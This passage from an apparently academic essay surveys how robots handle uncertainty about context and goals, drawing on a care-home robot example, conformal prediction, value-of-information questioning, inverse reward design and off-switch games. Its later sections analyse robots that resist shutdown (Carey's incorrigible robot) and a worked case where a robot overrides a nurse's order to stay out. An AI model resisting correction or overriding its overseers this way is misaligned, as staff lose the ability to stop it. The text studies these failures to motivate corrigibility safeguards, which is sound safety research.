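With 400 examples and an error rate of 15%, q is the 341st score, and the set of remaining options contains the correct one at least 85% of the time. This guarantee holds on average over the example sets a designer might collect, so Ren and colleagues adjust ε slightly to make it hold for 99% of those sets.

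The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. GPT-3.5, one of the models tested, favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. With GPT-3.5, the system still chose correct plans in 87% of kitchen scenarios, above its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% with a better model.

The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same source as the examples and people answer correctly. It also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the better model's plans were right 87% of the time, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, compared with 51% without any help. In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, with a target success rate of 75%. It succeeded in 74% of 50 trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. A simpler method,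 which added options until their probabilities reached a chosen total, asked in every trial and did no better.

KnowNo chooses between plans. If a designer used it to choose between contexts, its guarantee could hold even if the robot missed every emergency. Suppose that in each of the 400 examples, the robot is at the door of a room where somebody is lying down, and it assigns a probability of 55% to common room, 40% to bedroom and 5% to emergency. Of these examples, 220 are common rooms, 160 are bedrooms and 20 are emergencies. Each score is one minus the probability of the true context, so the scores are 0.45, 0.60 and 0.95 respectively. The 341st lowest score is 0.60, so the system keeps contexts with a probability of at least 0.40. At every door, the robot would ask whether this is a common room or a bedroom. These options include the right answer 95% of the time, which is well above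 the target, but they never include "emergency".

When the right option is missing, Ren and colleagues have the person halt the robot. Halting is sensible when the task involves a bowl, but it doesn't help somebody on the floor. A designer could require 85% coverage for each context separately, but would need enough recorded emergencies to calibrate on.

### Comparing asking with acting

KnowNo asks whenever more than one option remains, even when the choice matters little. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that estimates whether asking is worthwhile. REVOIR builds on assistance games, in which a machine helps a person without being given that person's goal.

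REVOIR has a language model propose several guesses about what the user wants and weight them by how well they fit the conversation. It then writes candidate questions and, for each guess, simulates how a user with that goal would answer. It estimates how well it could act after each answer, averages the results and subtracts a penalty for making the user read and reply. It asks the best question if that scores higher than acting immediately.

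Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for a user who has not said they prefer non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than a system that always asked. A model that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as the system that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

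Their other test, on ambiguous factual questions, included a version of REVOIR that valued only the reduction in uncertainty. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that version asked up to nine questions and still answered slightly less well than the original did after five or six. It kept asking until its uncertainty about what the user meant was gone, even when more questions no longer improved the answer.

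Raising the reasoning effort of ordinary prompted models did not make them better at deciding when to ask. They asked fewer questions, and their answers improved only slightly and unevenly. The models seem to have used the extra reasoning to answer the question as they had already understood it.

How much a robot needs to ask also depends on whether users can correct its mistakes. When they could, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods and relied on corrections, needing two to four questions and corrections in total. The version that valued only certainty gave marginally better answers at its best (0.58 against REVOIR's 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1), but needed 6.9 questions and corrections, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

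A robot can't rely on corrections as much as a software agent can. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how agents change when they move from computers to physical bodies, and lists irreversible actions among the main differences. A resident can tell a robot to leave the bedroom, but by then it has already intruded. A wrong turn in a corridor is easy to correct, so it makes sense for the robot to set off without asking.

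### From what a user wants to where the robot is

KnowNo and REVOIR resolve uncertainty about what a user wants. To resolve uncertainty about context instead, a designer would have to replace the guesses about the user's goal with a belief over contexts, and replace the user's satisfaction with the losses in each context. The mathematics stays the same, but several assumptions no longer hold.

REVOIR relies on a user who has made a request and will answer questions about it. Nobody has asked the care-home robot to do anything at the half-open door, and the person best placed to say what is happening may be unconscious. REVOIR's penalties also depend only on how many words the user has to read and write. At the door, the loss from waiting depends on the context, which the robot doesn't know. A ten-second delay hardly matters if the person is napping but adds a loss of 40 if they have collapsed.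 The designer would have to average that loss over the contexts, as in the calculation above.

Users are also the authority on what they want, but they can be wrong about what room the robot is in or whether the person inside is ill. The robot therefore has to allow for mistaken answers, and it may be able to find out these facts without asking anyone. REVOIR's results come from simulated users, so we don't yet know how well it handles real people's answers, even in the task it was built for.

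### What another look can settle

A robot can often answer a question about its context by looking. Suppose it can move slightly and see whether there is a bed in the room. When somebody is lying down, it would see a bed in 90% of bedrooms, 5% of common rooms and half of emergencies. If it sees a bed, it should call out, and if it doesn't, it should enter. Looking reduces the expected loss from 4.15 to 2.93, a gain of 1.22. If looking takes one second and adds a tenth as much loss as a ten-second wait, the net gain is 1.02. This is almost as much as the robot would gain by asking whether there is an emergency, and looking doesn't interrupt anyone.

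Liu and Yang (2026), in *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation*, tested looking and asking on a real robot arm with a camera on its hand. After each view, a vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, decided whether to look from somewhere else, ask the user or choose an object. Liu and Yang compared this method with two that could ask but not move the camera, and one that simply chose from the first view. They ran all four methods once in each of nine scenes, for 36 trials.

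| What the robot lacked | Look or ask | Ask only (two methods) | Choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear view of a label or surface (5 scenes) | 5 correct, no questions | 5 correct each, one question per scene | 2 correct |
| The user's preference among medicines (2 scenes) | 2 correct, one question per scene | 2 correct each, one or two questions per scene | None correct |
| Any view of the requested object (2 scenes) | 2 correct, one question in total | None correct | None correct |

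Nine scenes are too few to measure how reliable the method is. A robot that succeeded three times in four would still get all nine right about 8% of the time. In the two scenes that distinguish looking again from asking a person, the object was also where a fixed camera couldn't see it, so methods with a fixed camera were bound to fail.

Looking was not always quicker than asking. In one trial, the robot moved its camera 16 times to find out which of two books was the first volume, when one question would have settled it. But looking could also improve a question. In another trial, the robot read the labels on the medicines and then asked the user to choose between them by name. One of the methods with a fixed camera could only ask about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern", and when the user replied with the name of the medicine, it repeated the question.

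No camera angle could show which medicine the user wanted. At the half-open door, the robot can look for a bed, a fallen lamp or signs of breathing, but it can't see whether the resident is happy for it to come in or whether a nurse has just turned a lounge into a treatment room. Norms also apply to looking. A robot that leans through a bedroom door for a better view may intrude almost as much as one that enters, and the staff may not want it to use its camera there at all.

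### What a question implies

Asking for clarification can imply something the designer didn't intend. If somebody tells a robot to punch "the student" and the robot asks whether that means Alice or Bob, it sounds willing to punch one of them. Robots with conversational software could easily do this, because many systems asked for clarification as soon as they noticed an ambiguity, before checking whether the action was acceptable.

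In *Robot* (2018), Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines tested how people react to a robot's clarifying question. Sixty people imagined a robot in front of two important laboratory computers. They rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable it would be for the robot to destroy one, and how acceptable the robot would think it was. Half then read that they told the robot to destroy "the computer" and it asked whether they meant the left or the right one. The other half read a similar exchange about inspecting a computer. Everyone then gave the ratings again.

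The ratings rose more among people who had read about destroying a computer. The Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a difference between the groups than no difference, was about 9,400 for what people thought the robot would find acceptable and 107 for what they found acceptable themselves.

In *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019), Jackson and Williams repeated the experiment with 58 people and videos of a real Pepper robot, which asked which computer to knock over or inspect. The Bayes factors for the two differences were 331 and 310, and each difference was about one standard deviation, which is large. But the person's request, rather than the robot's question, might have caused the change. People might also have concluded that the computers weren't important after all.

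A later experiment shows that the request can't be the whole explanation. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020), Jackson and Williams showed 80 people a video in which a man alone in an office tells Pepper to steal the cash box. In one version, Pepper asks whether he means the green or the red one. In the other, it says that it can't steal either because stealing is forbidden. The request was the same in both, but compared with people who heard the refusal, those who heard the question thought that Pepper would find stealing more acceptable (a Bayes factor of about 12,900) and rated it as more acceptable themselves (a Bayes factor of 18.7). Participants gave no ratings before the video, so the experiment can't show how much the question weakened the norm and how much the refusal strengthened it. All three experiments also relied on ratings, so they don't show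 that anyone would behave differently.

Pepper's refusal came from a new method that simulates every interpretation of a command before the robot replies. If no interpretation is acceptable, the robot explains why. If only one is acceptable, the robot states that it is assuming that interpretation and acts on it. If several are acceptable, it asks only about those.

Jackson and Williams explain the effect with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people in a conversation expect each other's remarks to be relevant. Listeners assume that the robot wouldn't ask if the answer made no difference. Similarly, in terms of the value of information, a question has no value if the robot will refuse whatever the answer is, so a robot that asked only worthwhile questions would never ask it.

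The care-home robot can avoid some of this by asking about the context instead of the action. For example, it can ask "Is this somebody's bedroom?" rather than "Shall I go in?", which suggests that it is ready to enter a bedroom uninvited.

### Whom to ask and how far to trust the answer

The losses for calling out already include disturbing a person who is resting, but asking a question can break other norms. A robot reveals something private if it asks a visitor whether the resident in room 12 often falls, or asks a resident in front of guests whether she needs the toilet.

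The right person to ask depends on the question. A cleaner can say what kind of room it is, and a nurse can judge whether a person is ill. Only the resident, or someone authorized to speak for them, can allow the robot into the bedroom. A visitor with no authority over a room can still provide useful evidence by saying that it's a lounge, but telling the robot to go in doesn't change the norm.

People may also have their own reasons for giving a false answer. A resident who has fallen may insist that she is fine because she doesn't want to go to hospital, and a busy member of staff may say that everything is all right to get rid of the robot. The robot can treat answers as it treats camera images, by estimating how likely each one would be in each context. Suppose a passer-by, asked whether there is an emergency, would wrongly say "no" in 20% of emergencies and wrongly say "yes" in 5% of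 other cases. The value of asking then falls from 3.05 to 1.7, which is less than the 2 lost to the delay, so the robot should no longer ask.

An answer from somebody who always says that nothing is wrong has no value, and it is harmful if the robot believes it. The robot would then knock and wait at every door, with an expected loss of 6.1, instead of calling out, which has an expected loss of 4.15.

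An honest person can also give a wrong answer if the question is badly worded. In one of Liu and Yang's trials, the medicine the user wanted was out of the camera's view. The robot offered two other objects, and the user picked one of them. If the care-home robot asks whether a treatment room is a common room or a bedroom, a hurried nurse may choose the nearer description. Adding "or something else?" takes little time and lets people say that none of the options fits. Liu and Yang leave open what a robot should do when the user's answer contradicts what it sees.

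Even good questions become a burden in large numbers, so in the campus tour described earlier, Ayub and Wagner let their robot ask only three at each location. The care-home robot sees somebody lying down behind about 15 doors a day, and the same nurse might have to answer every time. The value of 2.15 is a limit for one interruption, and the fifteenth in a day probably burdens the nurse more than the first. The designer could raise the penalty for asking after each question, so that the robot saves later questions for the doors where most is at stake.

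### When no answer comes

Silence from the person behind the door is evidence of an emergency. Suppose the robot calls out "Are you all right?" If 90% of people who are well would answer and nobody who has collapsed would, silence raises the probability of an emergency from 5% to 34%. This is just above the 31% at which entering becomes the best action, so the robot should go in.

If only 80% of the people who are well answer, because many are asleep or hard of hearing, silence raises the probability of an emergency to just 21%, and the robot should stay at the door and try something else. The home would need to know how often its residents sleep through a call. The robot would learn less from a second call than from the first, because someone who slept through one call will probably sleep through the next. If it treated the two silences as independent, it would overestimate the probability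 of an emergency, as it would if it counted the same camera image twice.

If a nurse doesn't answer the robot's message, the robot shouldn't change its belief about what is happening in the room, because the nurse may be busy with another resident. The robot needs a deadline for each question and a default action if the deadline passes, and both should allow for the worst thing that might be happening while it waits. It can also call out from the doorway when it messages the nurse, so that a person who has collapsed doesn't have to wait for the nurse to see the message.

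## How this compares with uncertainty about the intended objective

A robot that doesn't know what kind of situation it is in can learn more by looking and asking. AI safety researchers have mostly studied uncertainty about the goal, where a robot may know its situation but not what people want it to achieve. They usually describe the goal with a reward function, which gives each outcome a number that the robot tries to maximize. A designer can easily leave something important out of this function, so several methods have the robot treat it as uncertain.

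### When the context selects the reward

The two problems share their mathematics. Suppose each context c selects a reward function R_c, and the reward for an action is minus its loss:

R_c(a) = −loss(a, c)

A belief over contexts is then also a belief over reward functions. At the half-open door, for example, the 5% chance of an emergency is also a 5% chance that the emergency's reward function is the right one. The belief-weighted rule chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

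*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) points out that a robot planning this way behaves as if it were certain of the average reward function. At the door, it would call out in either case. Its uncertainty makes a further difference only if it can learn something before it acts again, or if the designer makes it deliberately cautious. Methods for uncertain objectives use both learning and deliberate caution.

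### Reading a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to drive to a target. She expects dirt paths and grass, so she rewards the robot for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into the lava.

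Inverse reward design treats the function Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, and takes into account which environment she had in mind. Let φ(ξ) list the features of a path ξ, such as how many squares of each terrain it crosses, and let w be a list of weights for how good or bad each feature is. The reward for the path is w · φ(ξ). If Alice wrote the weights w̃ but really wants w\*, the likelihood is

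P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · w\* · φ̃)

M̃ is the training environment, φ̃ is the average list of features on the paths the robot would take there if it followed w̃, and β is larger for a more skilful designer. The formula assumes that Alice tends to write weights that produce good behaviour, by her true standards, in the environment she was thinking of. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights:

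P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights Alice could have written. Computing it exactly would mean planning a route for each choice of weights, so the researchers used approximations.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the calculation. The robot learns that Alice dislikes grass, but its belief about the weight on lava stays at the prior.

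A robot that averaged over these possibilities might still cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights from the belief and had the robot judge each step of a path by the worst reward in the sample:

choose the path that maximizes Σ min (wᵢ · φ(s))

The sum runs over the places s on the path, and the minimum is over the sampled weights wᵢ.

A worst-case rule like this depends on where zero is set in each reward function. Suppose the care home in the example added 50 to every loss in the emergency column because a collapse is bad however the robot responds. A robot using the belief-weighted rule would still call out. But the worst losses would become 50 for entering, 150 for knocking and 60 for calling out, so a robot using the worst-case rule would switch from calling out to entering. In an initial comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best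 results by measuring rewards relative to the average features from training.

Tests of the method used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. When the robot had a sensor reading for each terrain, including lava, it reliably avoided lava even though Alice had never penalized lava. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched in training gave different readings for lava. One gave the reading for the target and the other gave the reading for grass. The robot correctly went to a target that both sensors detected.

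A harder version replaced the terrain readings with 50 noisy measurements per square and gave the robot no lava detector. If Alice's reward function used the raw measurements, the robot did almost as well as before. If a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, every method did worse, because there was a good chance that it would label at least one lava square as a target. Designers of context classifiers face a similar risk, because a robot that labels a treatment room "bedroom" before it considers the norms loses the evidence that the room is unfamiliar.

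The method has drawbacks too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids everything new, even something good like a giant pot of gold. And the method can't be expected to work well unless the possible rewards it considers include one close to the true reward.

### A norm written for one context and met in another

A care home's norms can have the same gap as Alice's reward function. Suppose a manager writes "Wait for an answer before entering a bedroom" while thinking of residents who are well. As long as nobody collapses, this rule leads to the same behaviour as one with an exception for emergencies, so the wording is weak evidence of which rule the manager wants.

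How much the robot can infer from a missing exception depends on how likely it is that the manager thought of emergencies. Suppose the robot starts out undecided about whether the manager wants an exception for emergencies, and a manager who thought of them and wanted an exception would write it down 90% of the time. If there is a 30% chance that the manager thought of emergencies, the missing exception lowers the probability that the manager wants one from 50% to 42%. If the manager certainly thought of them, the probability falls to 9%.

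So a robot shouldn't assume that every norm lapses in an unusual context. A ban on propping open fire doors is meant for emergencies, and a robot that assumed it applied only on ordinary days would break it in an emergency.

The robot could also ask its designer. In active inverse reward design, the robot shows the designer several candidate reward functions and asks which produces the best behaviour in one training environment. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) extends this to batches of environments that the robot encounters in use. The designer answers the same question separately for each environment in the batch, and the robot plans cautiously while it is still unsure.

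On simulated 12-by-12 grids, the older method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers, but never found the exact reward function. A single environment often didn't bring out all of the function's features. Liampas's method found the exact function after 30 answers with batches of five environments, and after 10 answers, all to a single question, with batches of ten. When each batch introduced features the robot had never seen, the method reached the best behaviour after about 40 answers.

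If this carries over to norms, the home's manager should answer one question about many kinds of door rather than many questions about one door. But in the experiment, a program that knew the true reward function gave all the answers. A real designer would find it hard to judge a list of weights and might not know exactly what they wanted. Liampas's cautious planner also sometimes stayed near its starting point and passed up safe, highly rewarded routes.

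### Letting a person decide

An assistance game is a more general model of learning from people. A person and a robot try to maximize the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot must infer it from what the person says and does. REVOIR, the method for deciding when to ask questions, is one application of this model. Finding the best behaviour in an assistance game takes a lot of computation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Assistance Zero as the first method that works at a large scale. Assistance Zero helped effectively in a version of Minecraft with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

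Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a small assistance game to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot has an action in mind. It can act at once without giving the person a say, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's gain from waiting is

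Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average under the robot's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

Suppose a resident has invited the care-home robot into her bedroom, so it has no doubt about the context. Tidying her bedside table is worth 10 if she wants it tidy and −10 if she wants everything left within reach. The robot is 60% sure that she wants it tidy. If it tidies without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it asks first and she always answers correctly, it tidies only when she wants it to, and the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. Letting her decide therefore gains 4.

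In general, if the robot has a probability p of at least 50% that she wants the table tidy, and she gives the wrong answer with probability q, the gain is

Δ = 10 · (1 − p − q)

| Robot's confidence | She never errs | She errs 5% of the time | She errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |

The robot gains by waiting only if the resident is less likely to be wrong than it is, so she has to be more reliable as it becomes more confident. The table is also based on the assumption that waiting causes no loss. If the interruption caused a loss of 1, a robot with 90% confidence would gain nothing by waiting, even for a resident who never erred.

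Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to wait for someone who might make a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the person first communicates their preferences. When the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

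Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. A designer also can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be too unsure to pick a useful action to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, which is another reason to want calibrated beliefs.

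The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the robot knows which system the deletion program was written for.

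| Operating system | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | 5 |

If the four combinations are equally likely and the robot always waits for approval, the two can average at most 1. They can average 1.75 if the robot runs the old program without asking and waits only when it has the new one.

This example involves uncertainty about a fact rather than about what the person wants, so the result applies directly to uncertainty about context. A nurse at a desk can't see who is lying behind the door, and the robot may not know which rooms the home has converted. Garber and colleagues proved that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision. The robot could send the nurse a picture, though the norms for bedrooms may forbid that.

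### Where the two problems differ

A robot can often check its context by looking, but it can't see what a person wants. A mistaken belief about the person's objective can therefore last much longer than one about the robot's context.

Norms also protect people who aren't giving the orders. Suppose a visitor asks the robot to fetch a sweater from a resident's bedroom while she is asleep. The sweater is worth 5 to him, and the intrusion is a loss of 20 to her. In the off-switch game, the robot would propose to go in and the visitor would approve. This would happen even if the robot knew his wishes perfectly and he never made a mistake, because the game doesn't count her loss.

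If the designer added the sleeping resident's loss to the reward, the robot would refuse to go in. But it would go in if the visitor wanted the sweater enough for it to count as 25. Many people would say that no matter how much he wants the sweater, he isn't entitled to override her privacy, and that the norm binds whatever the expected value of breaking it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for values of this kind, where no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one. However, these values have the same problem as the strict rankings discussed earlier, because a tiny chance that the top norm applies can determine what the robot does.

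### Norms as a separate target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles instead of trying to satisfy preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences collected in one context don't carry over to others. When people rate how well a chatbot followed instructions, they judge one kind of quality in one kind of task. A reward function learned from these ratings may work for that task, but it doesn't represent what the same people want in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that companies already train chatbots on norms while calling them preferences. For example, someone who rates an answer for harmlessness is applying a standard, not saying what they would enjoy reading.

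Another reason is that people who disagree about values can still agree on rules. The visitor and the sleeping resident may never agree on how much a sweater matters compared with the resident's privacy, but both can accept a rule against entering bedrooms uninvited. A robot that follows negotiated norms also has less to learn, because it needs to know a limited set of constraints rather than everyone's preferences.

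The natural reply is to make the reward function vary with the context, give weight to other people's interests, and subtract a penalty for each broken norm, like the weights in the robot vacuum cleaner. If the penalties are large enough, a robot that maximizes this reward can make the same choices as one that treats the norms as rules, at least when it knows the context and the benefits have an upper limit.

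Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a context-sensitive reward may be adequate for a system with limited scope, but warn that it can give the system a reason to manipulate the context. A robot penalized for entering bedrooms but not common rooms might move a sofa into a bedroom so that it counts as a common room. They also argue that if preferences remain the target, the robot has no way to judge whether social pressure has shaped them badly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises the more basic problem that an assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person's values fit into a single function at all.

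For a single decision, the choice between the two designs matters less than the size of the penalties, but the choice matters more when the robot learns. If the robot learns one combined reward from the people who give it orders, a visitor who sends it into other residents' rooms every week will teach it that privacy is worth little. If it stores norms separately, it can treat the visitor's orders as evidence of what he wants and leave the norm unchanged. The home would then need to decide whose behaviour counts as evidence about its norms, which is easier than deciding how to weigh everyone's wishes against each other.

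### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

A robot defers in the off-switch game because the person may know something it doesn't. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove this reason. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is another name for the assistance game.)

In Carey's example, a hidden number θ describes what the person wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. A safe action is worth 1 in both cases. There is a 10% chance that the robot's code has a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot is still unsure about θ and learns about it from the person. But it calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it prefers this action whatever the person tells it about θ.

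The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of cases, and the person then loses 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, which is more than the person can gain at best (2). An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the robot values switching off at zero and carrying on at 2 or more. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply to this robot, because the theorem assumes that the robot has the correct belief given its evidence. The faulty robot can't have that belief, since the true reward function isn't among those it considers.

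A robot with an incomplete list of contexts can fail in the same way. Suppose the care-home robot's list doesn't include treatment rooms, and a nurse has sedated a patient in one and stepped into the corridor. The robot sees a person lying down, calls out and gets no answer. With the figures used earlier, this raises its probability of an emergency from 5% to 34%. Then it notices a bloodstained dressing, which it considers 100 times as likely in an emergency as in the other two contexts, and the probability rises to 98%.

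The nurse tells the robot to stay out. The robot expects staff to give this order in 90% of bedrooms, 10% of common rooms and, by mistake, 5% of emergencies. Its probability of an emergency falls only to 86%, so it goes in. The nurse was right, but the robot had no hypothesis that explained both the dressing and the order, so it concluded that she was probably mistaken.

One reply to Carey's objection is to have the robot check whether its hypotheses fit. In a method that Carey discusses, the robot obeys the person for a trial period while it predicts their instructions. If it predicts them poorly, it defers from then on. This catches many errors, but not all. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It correctly predicts that the person will choose "the action", passes the test, and then always carries out the bad version. The check for unfamiliar scenes described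 earlier could similarly miss the treatment room if the room looks much like a bedroom.

Having the right hypotheses isn't always enough either. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, analyse a task in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, putting a block at the side is the only useful move for the shape the person wants, but one of two useful moves for the other shape. The robot therefore considers this move twice as likely if the person wants the first shape. If its belief in that shape was b, the move raises it to

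2b / (1 + b)

This is below one half whenever b is below one third. A robot that starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape will therefore build it, and no move by the person can prevent this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot assume that people choose their moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made the other move just as easily, so placing the block at the side now identifies the first shape. In the ideal case of a fully rational person, the robot can then correct itself whatever it believed before. Similarly, if a nurse closes a door in front of the care-home robot, the robot should assume that the nurse did so partly to tell it something, even though people close doors for many reasons. Earlier researchers warned that this assumption can mislead a robot when people aren't trying to tell it anything. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac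 argue that it still makes the robot easier to steer. Their evidence is a proof and a simulated block task, with no human participants.

Carey prefers a small, simple shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. In Carey's example, a robot that must obey the switch gives the person an average value of 0.9 instead of a loss. But a faulty robot that can avoid the place where the switch works will do so. Rewarding it as much for shutting down as it expects to get from carrying on doesn't reliably prevent this, because even a slight benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make the robot prefer avoiding it.

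Later work tries to remove this incentive. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that counteracts an agent's incentive to resist changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in a large class of simulated worlds without hostile forces. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deferring to people and keeping the off switch accessible above the task. Nayebi proves that an agent with these values accepts correction in a single round of the off-switch game even when neither side sees everything, and that the chance of a safety violation stays bounded over many steps when the agent has learned its values imperfectly. These guarantees don't cover an agent that an attacker has modified, and no general procedure can determine whether such an agent will ever resist correction.

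An agent that modifies itself can also lose a hypothesis that its designer included. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent optimizing for a narrow measure of success may discard concepts such as consent or harm if they seem irrelevant to its score. It would then treat people's corrections about consent as noise or isolated exceptions. This is a theoretical argument, not a finding about systems in use.

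The simplest safeguard for the care-home robot is a stop command from staff that works whatever the robot believes. It would have kept the robot out of the treatment room. It would also stop the robot in the 5% of emergencies where a nurse gives the command by mistake, but the nurse would be close enough to help. A visitor who gives the command may not know what has happened and may leave. The home could have the robot obey him too, provided it alerts a nurse at the same time.
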